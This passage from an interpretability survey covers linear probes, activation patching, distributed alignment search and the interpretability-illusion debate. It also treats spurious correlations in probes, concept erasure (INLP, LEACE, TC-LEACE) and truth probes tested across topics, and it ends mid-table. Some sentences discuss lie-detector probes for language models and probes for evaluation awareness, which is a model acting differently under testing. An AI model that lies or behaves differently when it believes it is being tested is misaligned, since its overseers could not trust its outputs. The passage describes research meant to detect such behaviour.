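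The point at which a probe reads the model's activations may also matter. At the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, a probe predicted overthinking with only 54.4% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The more successful probe read the end of the finished answer, so it may have detected traces of a mistake that had already happened. Adding the opposite of those traces to later activations would not necessarily prevent the next mistake.

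Liu's probe for overthinking was weak, so the failure to steer is little evidence about concepts that are easy to read. Liu cites stronger cases. Basu and colleagues (2026) could detect hazards in clinical triage from a model's activations with an AUROC of 98%, but four kinds of edit failed to improve the model's decisions. Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models that call software tools, where a probe scored 99% but the model did not necessarily act on the information. Nadaf (2026) documented the reverse, behaviour that researchers could steer but not decode from the activations.

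## Can a concept's direction be found from its effect on behaviour?

A probe learns its direction from labels, and researchers find out only afterwards whether editing along that direction changes the network's output. Even causal probes that use only high-capacity directions learn from labels. The alternative is to swap the part of the activation along a direction between inputs, and train the direction until each swap has the effect that the concept should have.

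### Swapping activations between two sentences

This kind of exchange is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Take two openings that differ only in the number of the subject. The base is "The boy near the cars" and the source is "The boys near the cars". A language model should continue the base with "is" and the source with "are". To test whether some layer holds the number that the verb depends on, we proceed as follows:

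1. Run the model on the source and save the layer's activation at the last token, "cars".
2. Run the model on the base and pause at the same layer and token.
3. Overwrite part of the base's activation with the matching part of the source's.
4. Let the computation continue, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

If "are" is now more likely, the swapped part carried something that affects the verb. Overwriting the whole activation would be a weak test, because it would bring along everything the model had computed about the source at that token. To swap only what lies along a direction $v$ of length 1, we use

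$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the base's activation is $(1,2)$ and the source's is $(5,4)$. Their projections onto $v$ are 2.2 and 6.2, so the swap adds $4v$ to the base's activation and gives $(3.4, 5.2)$. The new activation has the source's component along $v$ and the base's component perpendicular to $v$.

In steering, the researcher chooses how far to move the activation. In a swap, the two inputs determine this, so if their subjects have the same number, swapping along a good direction for number should change almost nothing. We can also test for side effects without a validation probe. If the source is "The boy near the car", it differs from the base only in the number of the other noun, so the model should still give "is" a higher probability than "are" after the swap.

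### Distributed alignment search

Early interchange interventions swapped whole neurons, which works badly when a concept is spread over neurons that also carry other concepts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns what to swap.

A tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1 illustrates the idea. The hypothesis is that the network stores the two inputs separately and then combines them. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two hidden entries add up to more than 1.8. Take $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,1)$ as the source. If we replace the base's first input with the source's, the hypothesis predicts "true", because both inputs are then 1.

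The hidden activations are $(-0.34, 0.94)$ for the base and $(0.60, 1.28)$ for the source. Replacing the base's first activation with the source's gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which adds up to 1.54, so the network wrongly answers "false". But if we first undo the rotation, the activations become $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Swapping the first entry now gives $(1,1)$, which rotates back to $(0.60, 1.28)$. The sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true", so it stores the inputs separately, but along rotated directions rather than in separate neurons.

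In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which can rotate or reflect activations without changing lengths or angles. It computes $Rh$ for both inputs, replaces the first $k$ entries of the base's vector with the source's, and converts the result back with $R^\top$. If $M$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ entries and sets the others to zero, the new activation is

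$$h' = R^{\top}\big(M R h_{\text{source}} + (I-M) R h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The training target comes from the hypothesised algorithm. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, notes its output $y^*$, and trains $R$ to reduce

$$-\log p(y^* \mid \text{base},\; h \leftarrow h')$$

averaged over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed. For the two sentences about boys, $y^*$ is "are". When $k=1$, the first row of $R$ is the direction $v$.

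With a larger $k$, DAS can handle some features that steering with one vector can't. For example, if a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, replacing the activation's component in the plane of the circle with the source's component moves the activation exactly to the source's day.

According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), researchers still usually summarise the evidence with one number, interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

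Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair, then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 100%, while a search through groups of neurons reached at most 60%. In the third layer, DAS did little better than chance (50%). For an alternative algorithm that stored only the identity of the first object, DAS stayed near 50% in every layer, so it could not fit just any hypothesis to this network.

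Even when DAS finds a subspace with perfect accuracy, it can be unclear which concept the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". At layer 9, DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails the other, again with 100% accuracy. But they could split it almost perfectly into parts that held the identities of the two words. BERT may therefore not have computed the entailment by layer 9, since later layers could compute it from the words.

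### Comparing DAS with a probe

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAVEL*, to test whether methods can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, the researchers run Llama-2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the "continent" part of an activation with the same part from an activation for Tokyo. The model should then output "Asia", but after the same swap in "People in Paris speak", it should still output "French".

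The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The table gives the average of the two, in percent, at each method's best layer. The researchers tested every method on things missing from its training data and, separately, on new wordings of the prompts.

| Method | Training signal | New things | New prompts |
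|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations, then labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | swaps, including side effects | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing should score about 50, because its Cause score would be 0 and its Iso score close to 100. Swapping the probe's subspace scored no better than leaving the activations alone. DAS scored six or seven points higher than that, and higher still when its training also penalised changes to other attributes.

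The benchmark favours DAS, which was both trained and tested on swaps. The probe was RLACE, the adversarial method for finding directions to erase, so the results don't show how well logistic regression or a mean difference would have done. They do show that finding the directions whose erasure best stops linear probes from predicting a label is a poor substitute for training on the intended effect.

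None of the supervised methods isolated certain attributes well. A swap that changed a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude were also hard to separate. Huang and colleagues point out that the model may not represent such attributes separately, in which case no method could score 100.

### What the researcher has to supply

DAS needs pairs of inputs and the correct output after each swap, rather than labelled inputs, so the concept must affect the output in a way the researcher can predict. This is easy for a subject's grammatical number and much harder for a model's awareness that someone is testing it. The network must usually also perform the task well. Huang and colleagues generally kept only prompts that Llama answered correctly.

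The correct outputs come from a causal hypothesis, which someone has to propose first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". Researchers choose an algorithm, then look for the parts of the network that match it. If nobody thinks of the right algorithm, the search can't find it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that existing methods require the whole algorithm in executable form, although training uses only the algorithm's output after a swap.

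In the original method, the researcher also has to choose how many dimensions to swap, usually by trying several numbers. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version, Boundless DAS, that learns this number along with the rotation.

### A swap that opens a dormant pathway

DAS rewards any direction that produces the right output, whether or not the network normally uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can go wrong. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden entries:

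$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third entry does the copying. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second would affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input.

Now combine the disconnected and dormant entries into the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, and swap along it from a source with $x=5$ into a base with $x=1$. The activations are $(5,0,5)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Their projections differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $(2,2,0)$:

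$$(1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad y = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The swap produces exactly the source's output, even though the third entry, which normally carries the input, still holds 1. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected entry, and the swap turned it into a change in the dormant one. No input to this network produces $(3,2,1)$, because the second entry is always 0 without the swap. An interchange intervention can therefore create an unnatural activation even though it takes all its values from real inputs.

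The MLP layers of a transformer have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768 numbers for the residual stream. There are therefore at least 2,304 dimensions along which the hidden activation can change without affecting the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect object identification task, where GPT-2 should complete "Mary and John went out. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name to avoid predicting it, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this position in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped the values along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model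 predict the wrong name.

The first column of results below shows the percentage by which the swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed. The second column shows how often the model's prediction changed to the wrong name.

| What was swapped | Preference removed (%) | Predictions changed (%) |
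|---|---|---|
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP: whole activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that later layers cannot read, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect survived both checks. Every direction there is connected to some later component, so the researchers instead removed the part that three attention heads important for the task could not read. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token must pass through it.

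### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to $(0,0,1)$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as correct in the copying network. This direction also has a disconnected part, and removing it leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculated that swapping with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

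That result depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues define the swap for directions of length 1. If we rescale the vector to length 1, the swap gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so the correct direction passes. But the misleading direction has the same connected part after rescaling, so it passes too. In a network with one linear output, the test cannot distinguish the two.

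The reply's more general point is more convincing. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in their small example are somewhat arbitrary, because in a rotated version of the hidden layer the misleading direction would look like the correct one. Their argument depends on treating the MLP and the residual stream as meaningful units that one shouldn't mix.

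Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They got about the same accuracy, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, but they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Halving a preference may mean little. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved, but the model still predicts that name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that three components with an effect like the MLP's would together change the prediction.

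In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, training a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that training a direction on one pair can produce one that just returns the source's answer. This weakens the experiment as evidence about normal uses of DAS, in which a direction is trained on many pairs and tested on others.

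The objection still applies to claims about where a network carries a concept. A successful swap in one component doesn't show that the component normally carries the concept, and swapping the whole component is an easy check. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. That direction can't reflect anything the MLP learned, which weakens a reply Wu and colleagues could make, that the MLP contains two real pathways that usually cancel out.

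### When the map can be nonlinear

DAS assumes that a rotation will expose the concept, so it can miss concepts that the network stores nonlinearly. The obvious extension is to replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(M\phi(h_{\text{source}}) + (I-M)\phi(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on $\phi$, swaps can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, and makes these assumptions:

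- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Pimentel, one of the paper's authors, had used the second assumption in his argument that activations keep all the information in a sentence. In this paper, the assumption lets the map work like a lookup table. From the activations for "The boy near the cars" and "The boys near the cars", an unlimited map can identify both texts. It can then map the swapped combination back to an activation that makes the model output "are". The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, so the swap succeeds even if the network never represented the subject's number.

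To test whether such a map can be learned from data, and not just proved to exist, Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS experiments. Nonlinear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, so their results no longer showed where the network compared the objects. The most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy even on an untrained network.

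They also repeated the task with the two names on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training. A linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress and became nearly perfect only by the end.

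Despite these results, maps can still fail in practice. The algorithm that stored the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear maps, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough. On the language task, a map trained on one set of names failed on new ones.

### The same problem as a powerful probe

Sutter and colleagues compare their result with the older worry that a powerful probe learns the task itself. A flexible alignment map can cause the same problem in interventions, which seemed to avoid it because the output comes from the network and not from the probe. The map can compute the answer and then choose an activation that makes the network produce it, so the network's later layers only have to turn that activation into a word.

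The remedies used for probes also apply to interventions. An untrained network gives a baseline, and Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues (2024) had already adapted control tasks to interventions. Testing on new names checks for memorisation, just as testing a probe on new words does. Failure on new names suggests that much of the nonlinear maps' success was memorisation, so high accuracy is more convincing when the test inputs share as little as possible with the training inputs.

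Restricting the map to rotations only partly solves the problem. Geiger and colleagues had already found that DAS could manipulate an untrained network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps sometimes had higher accuracy than the language model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

*Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesised variable. In one experiment, maps more flexible than a rotation found a pathway through which a subject's gender controlled the verb's grammatical number. A researcher who tested only whether the verb changed could have mistaken this pathway for a representation of number. The paper adds that such a pathway doesn't rule out a real representation of number elsewhere, perhaps a nonlinear one.

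*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses a fixed map instead of a learned one. It simplifies a network by keeping some of its activations and replacing the rest, and the map reads only the kept activations. A fixed map cannot learn the task, but the method does not search for concepts in other directions, which DAS was introduced to do.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) separates two claims that high accuracy can seem to support: that a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, and that researchers have located each of the algorithm's variables in the network. The first claim does not establish the second. To locate a variable, researchers also have to justify the map they used, for example by showing that a simple map works on new inputs and fails on an untrained network.

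## How do features correlated with the concept get into a probe?

Training a probe favours any direction that separates the labelled examples, so if another feature separates them as well as the concept does, the probe may read that feature instead.

Correlated features can get into a probe through vague labels. Suppose a researcher asks annotators to mark "toxic" texts without defining the word, and they mostly mark texts that contain swearing. A probe trained on these labels will detect swearing. Testing on held-out texts won't reveal the mistake, because the same annotators labelled them.

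Even with precise labels, a probe can also learn a correlated feature if the dataset rarely separates that feature from the concept. When a language model makes a true statement, it is usually also following its instructions, so a probe meant to detect truth can detect compliance instead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested this with characters whose role requires false statements. Most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, while a new probe trained partly on examples where truth and instructions conflict reached 0.98. The earlier probes were still far better than guessing, so compliance probably explains only part of what they detected.

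A probe can pick up correlated features even when its training set has equal numbers of positive and negative examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained linear probes on datasets balanced this way and found that the probes were often highly accurate while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A more direct check is to test how well a suspected shortcut predicts the label by itself. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looks for a direction that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary use, compares its probes with classifiers that use only a prompt's length or its special tokens.

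Sharkey and colleagues warn that spurious correlations are a considerable risk because an activation has so many entries. They accept that a correlated feature is sometimes good enough for reading a concept, if the correlation also holds in the data researchers will use the probe on. Even then, the correlated feature is a problem for editing, because the edit changes it too.

### A feature the probe doesn't need

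In these cases the other feature helps the probe fit its labels. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe may use another feature even when the concept's own feature already gives perfect accuracy.

The result concerns maximum-margin probes, which maximize the distance (the margin) between the boundary and the nearest training example. If some boundary separates the classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on its weights approaches the same direction as training continues.

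Call a probe clean if it uses only the concept's feature. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The network is fixed, and its activations hold the concept and the other feature in separate entries.
- The concept's entries alone separate the two classes perfectly.
- Among the examples closest to the clean probe's boundary, the other feature also separates the classes.
- The activations are centred, so the boundary passes through zero.

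The first two assumptions make it as easy as possible for the probe to be clean. Even so, the maximum-margin probe always gives the other feature some weight. When the concept occupies a single entry, the third condition is also necessary for this to happen, so the probe stays clean if the other feature does not separate the hardest examples.

To see why, tilt the clean probe's direction by a small angle $\theta$ towards the other feature. If a hard example lies at distance $M$ from the clean boundary and its other feature contributes $s > 0$ on the correct side, its new distance is

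$$M\cos\theta + s\sin\theta \approx M + s\,\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}M\theta^2.$$

For a small enough tilt, the gain $s\theta$ exceeds the loss. Easier examples may move closer to the boundary, but they start far enough away to allow for this.

Four examples are enough to show the effect. The first entry of each activation holds the other feature and the second holds the concept:

| Activation | Class | Distance using the concept only | Distance using $(1,1)$ | After projecting out $(1,1)$ |
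|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | positive | 1 | 1.41 | $(0,0)$ |
| $(-1,3)$ | positive | 3 | 1.41 | $(-2,2)$ |
| $(-1,-1)$ | negative | 1 | 1.41 | $(0,0)$ |
| $(1,-3)$ | negative | 3 | 1.41 | $(2,-2)$ |

The sign of the concept entry alone always gives the correct class, with a margin of 1. But the probe learns $(1,1)$, which weights both features equally, because its margin is larger, at 1.41.

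The other feature doesn't help predict the class, since it is positive for one example of each class and negative for the other. But it is related to the concept's strength, because the concept is weak (1 or $-1$) when the two features have the same sign and strong (3 or $-3$) when their signs differ. The probe uses the other feature to even out these differences in strength, much as a good detector cancels noise.

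The mean difference doesn't have this problem here, because the class averages are $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$ and their difference points along the concept alone. A strong penalty on the weights also moves logistic regression towards that direction. The lemma is therefore a reason for caution about probes with little or no penalty, which are common, more than about other ways of finding a direction.

### What happens when the probe guides erasure

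The first round of INLP would project out $(1,1)$, which damages the other feature and leaves the concept readable. Both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ become $(0,0)$, so their other feature can't be recovered. The remaining two examples can still be classified, because $(-1,3)$ becomes $(-2,2)$ and $(1,-3)$ becomes $(2,-2)$. A second round would remove that difference too, but only by sending every activation to $(0,0)$.

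If a later layer used only the other feature, its accuracy would fall after the first round, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network used the concept.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a probe uses both the concept's features and features correlated with it, the first round of INLP mixes them, and later projections cannot undo the mixing. If the probe uses only the correlated features, the first round damages those and leaves the concept untouched. Each further round that finds a new direction shrinks the activations, and enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

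They then looked for the same failures in RoBERTa on three tasks. The first was to decide whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, using sentence pairs from the MultiNLI dataset. The concept to remove was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "no" or "never". Such words are unusually common in contradictions, and *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for shortcuts in text classifiers, still lists negation among the features behind predictions of contradiction. The other two tasks used tweets. One was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept to remove, and the other was to classify sentiment, with the author's race as the concept.

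For each task, the researchers trained RoBERTa and a classifier on examples with only one value of the concept, such as sentences without negation, so that the concept could not help predict the task label. They then froze both and ran INLP on data where the task and concept labels agreed in a chosen share of examples, with 50% meaning no correlation. Since the classifier didn't use the concept, a good erasure method should not have changed its accuracy.

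Whenever the labels were correlated, accuracy fell to 50% on MultiNLI, no better than guessing, and below 60% on both Twitter tasks. Retraining the classifier after each round made the drop smaller, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on MultiNLI and the sentiment task once the labels agreed in over 80% of examples.

The probes' scores were misleading too. When the labels were uncorrelated, a probe for negation scored about 50%, which correctly suggested that the activations held no information about negation. The probe's accuracy rose with the correlation between negation and contradiction, because it could predict negation from the features for contradiction. These experiments are an especially harsh test of INLP, since there was almost no concept for it to remove. They show that INLP can do great damage when a probe seems to detect a concept that the network barely represents, but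 they don't measure the typical damage in a network that represents both the concept and the feature correlated with it.

INLP can make a classifier rely on a correlated feature even when it is stopped early. In a synthetic task, a classifier had to detect number words in texts whose length was correlated with the answer. At a correlation of 80%, the researchers stopped INLP when the classifier's accuracy first dropped. By then, changing a text's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had not relied on length. The projection had mixed length into the feature that the classifier used.

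### A score for reliance on the wrong feature

Researchers can rarely change one feature of a real text and leave everything else alone, as Kumar and colleagues did with length. They therefore proposed a spuriousness score that needs only labels. It uses the minority examples, where the usual correlation fails, such as contradictions without negation and non-contradictions with it. If $A$ is a classifier's accuracy on these examples and $A^*$ is the accuracy of a clean classifier, the score is

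$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{A}{A^*}\right|.$$

If a clean classifier gets 80% of the minority examples right and the tested one gets 60%, the score is 0.25. To score a probe, the researcher swaps the roles of task and concept. On the synthetic texts, the score correlated with the effect of changing the length at 0.83 or 0.95, depending on how many labels were wrong.

The score needs both labels for every example and a clean classifier for comparison. Because the score is an absolute value, a classifier that does better than the clean one also gets a positive score, so researchers should look at the accuracies too.

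Kumar and colleagues also used this score to test adversarial removal, in which a network learns to make a probe fail. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal reduced the classifier's reliance on negation without eliminating it. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level of the correlation between negation and contradiction. Successful removal would have given the same accuracy, because the features for contradiction would still predict negation that well, so we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether the network had removed negation itself.

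### Do counterfactual edits avoid the problem?

Canby and colleagues reply that critics have tested for these failures only in linear erasure but have used them to argue against all causal probing. In their experiments, AlterRep was far more reliable than INLP at BERT's last layer even though both use the same classifiers, so a different editing method can produce a much better edit from the same imperfect probes.

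They also object that earlier critics asked whether a network could be retrained to use a removed property, when the question is whether the existing network uses it. This objection is less convincing against Kumar and colleagues, who kept the network and its classifier frozen in their main INLP experiments.

AlterRep's advantage came entirely from completeness. Its edit selectivity was slightly lower than INLP's, and damage to other features is what Kumar and colleagues were most concerned about. The four examples show how an edit can be complete without being selective. Two rounds of INLP find the directions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. With a strength of 1, an AlterRep edit towards the negative class then gives

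$$(1,1) \to (-1,-1), \qquad (-1,3) \to (1,-3).$$

Both edits completely reverse the concept, but they also reverse the other feature, so if the output changed, we couldn't tell which reversal caused it. Counterfactual edits therefore avoid the problem of the concept surviving the edit, but something else can still change along with the concept.

### Erasing the wrong association

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other removal methods based on probes will fail in similar ways. Mean projection and LEACE use class averages instead of a trained probe, and on the four examples both remove the concept completely and leave the other feature intact. Mean projection sends the examples to $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, with one example of each class at each point.

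These methods have a different problem when the concept is correlated with a task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share a network's activations on chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung. The activations may also reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, which is private information about past treatment. In a dataset of 19,237 X-rays, 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without a tube.

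Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore guess who had a tube without seeing the activations, with an AUROC of 0.886. He and colleagues call this imputation. A hospital can prevent only conditional leakage, which is any further information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE removes the overall association, including the part that comes from the diagnosis.

Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax is $d$ points higher for patients who have one, with or without a tube. Let $m_1$ be the average score of patients with a tube but no pneumothorax, and $m_0$ the average for those with neither. Across all diagnoses, patients with a tube average $m_1 + 0.88d$ and the rest average $m_0 + 0.11d$. LEACE makes these averages equal, so

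$$m_1 - m_0 = -0.77\,d.$$

Patients with a tube must now score lower than patients without one who have the same diagnosis. If the score still detects pneumothorax ($d \neq 0$), it must leak information about the tube. He and colleagues proved this for any linear score whenever the task and the concept are correlated. *Null It Out* had suggested that a concept could remain readable within a subset after erasure, and here the erasure guarantees that it does.

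Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the covariance between the activations and the tube separately within each diagnosis. Fitting it requires labels for both the tube and the diagnosis, but the result is a single edit that can be applied to new images without knowing their diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs for activations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. For the two rows on tubes, the researchers used whichever probe, linear or nonlinear, did better on validation data.

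| What the probe predicts | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The last row shows that the activations still revealed something beyond the diagnosis after LEACE. A hospital might have missed this because the overall score for tubes was below 0.886. TC-LEACE gave about the same protection within each diagnosis and avoided 76% of the linear probe's drop in pneumothorax detection.

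LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC mainly for treated patients (those with a tube), as the equation predicts. In comparisons of pneumothoraces with images that showed neither condition, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.614 for patients with a tube and from 0.886 to 0.808 for those without.

Neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE protects well against nonlinear probes, and much of the remaining leakage is to these probes. Among images with the same diagnosis, a logistic regression detected tubes with an AUROC of only 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after TC-LEACE. The medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

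He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. Conditional leakage persisted in all four networks, but TC-LEACE preserved noticeably more task information than LEACE only when the attributes were strongly correlated. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For weakly correlated attributes, LEACE is simpler and preserves nearly as much task information.

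### Choosing better training data

The most common remedy is balanced subsampling, which means discarding examples until the concept and the other feature are independent. Canby and colleagues did this for the probes they used to evaluate their edits. It worked in Kumar and colleagues' experiment on MultiNLI, where INLP did not ruin the classifier when the labels were uncorrelated.

Balancing the data does not help with the four examples, because they are already balanced. A maximum-margin probe depends only on the examples nearest its boundary, so removing others does not change it. Balancing is more useful for the mean difference, which depends on every example. If $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ each occurred three times, the mean difference would change from $(0,4)$ to $(1,3)$, and removing the extra copies would restore it.

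Another remedy is to use matched pairs, which differ in the concept and agree on everything else. The four examples already form such pairs. The other feature is 1 in both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-3)$, and $-1$ in both $(-1,3)$ and $(-1,-1)$. A probe trained on the pooled examples still learns the direction $(1,1)$. Subtracting the negative member of each pair from the positive one solves the problem, because both differences are $(0,4)$.

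Researchers can also add a counterpart to each example that reverses the concept without changing its strength. For the four examples, this adds $(1,-1)$, $(-1,-3)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,3)$. The hardest positive examples are now $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so the other feature no longer separates the hardest examples, and the maximum-margin probe becomes clean. Kumar and colleagues recommend training on such counterfactual texts, but warn that the result depends on how varied the texts are. The texts are also hard to write for many concepts. Negating a sentence is easy, but nobody knows exactly how a tweet would change if its author were of a different gender.

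Conditioning means training the probe on examples that share one value of the other feature. In this example, it still finds the right direction for an edit. Among the examples where the other feature is 1, the probe has to separate $(1,1)$ from $(1,-3)$, and the best direction is $(0,1)$. The best direction is the same where the other feature is $-1$. But conditioning doesn't find a threshold that works for all examples. The first probe places its boundary at a concept value of $-1$ and the second at 1, so $(-1,-1)$ lies exactly on the first probe's boundary.

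Ravfogel and colleagues used a form of conditioning when they trained their relative-clause probes only on past-tense verbs, which look the same in the singular and the plural. Conditioning requires discarding much of the data. Examples with the same label may also differ in strength. Two tweets can both be positive while one is far more enthusiastic, and a probe can still use that difference.

All of these remedies require the researcher to know which other features are correlated with the concept. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes whitening the activations before training, which doesn't require this knowledge. A maximum-margin probe relies more on features that vary widely, because a small weight on such a feature is enough to separate the classes. Whitening removes this bias. In a simulation, a spurious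 feature varied five times as widely as the real one and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. With whitening, the probe was almost perfectly accurate on the test data as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples.

Whitening doesn't help with the four examples. After whitening, a maximum-margin probe is the one with the smallest sum of squared scores among those that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$ give all four examples a score of exactly 1, which is the smallest sum possible. A preference for widely varying features doesn't explain why the probe uses the other feature, since that feature varies less than the concept here.

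## Do probes still work on data unlike their training data?

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the same dataset it was trained on. This rarely reveals whether the probe relies on a feature that is only correlated with the concept. In use, the probe has to work on other topics, other writers and longer texts. Truth has been the main test case, because a lie detector for language models is only useful if it works on statements nobody has checked.

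### Truth across topics

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false statements by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a probe with three hidden layers on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

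Average accuracy was 71% at the best layer of the language model OPT-6.7b and 83% at the best layer of LLaMA2-7b. A classifier of the same design scored only 54% on BERT's representations of the sentences. OPT also scored 54% when given a few labelled examples and asked directly. Accuracy varied by topic, ranging in LLaMA2-7b from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities.

### Negated sentences

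Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the range over three layers:

| Topic | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated, after training on negations from the other topic |
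|---|---|---|---|
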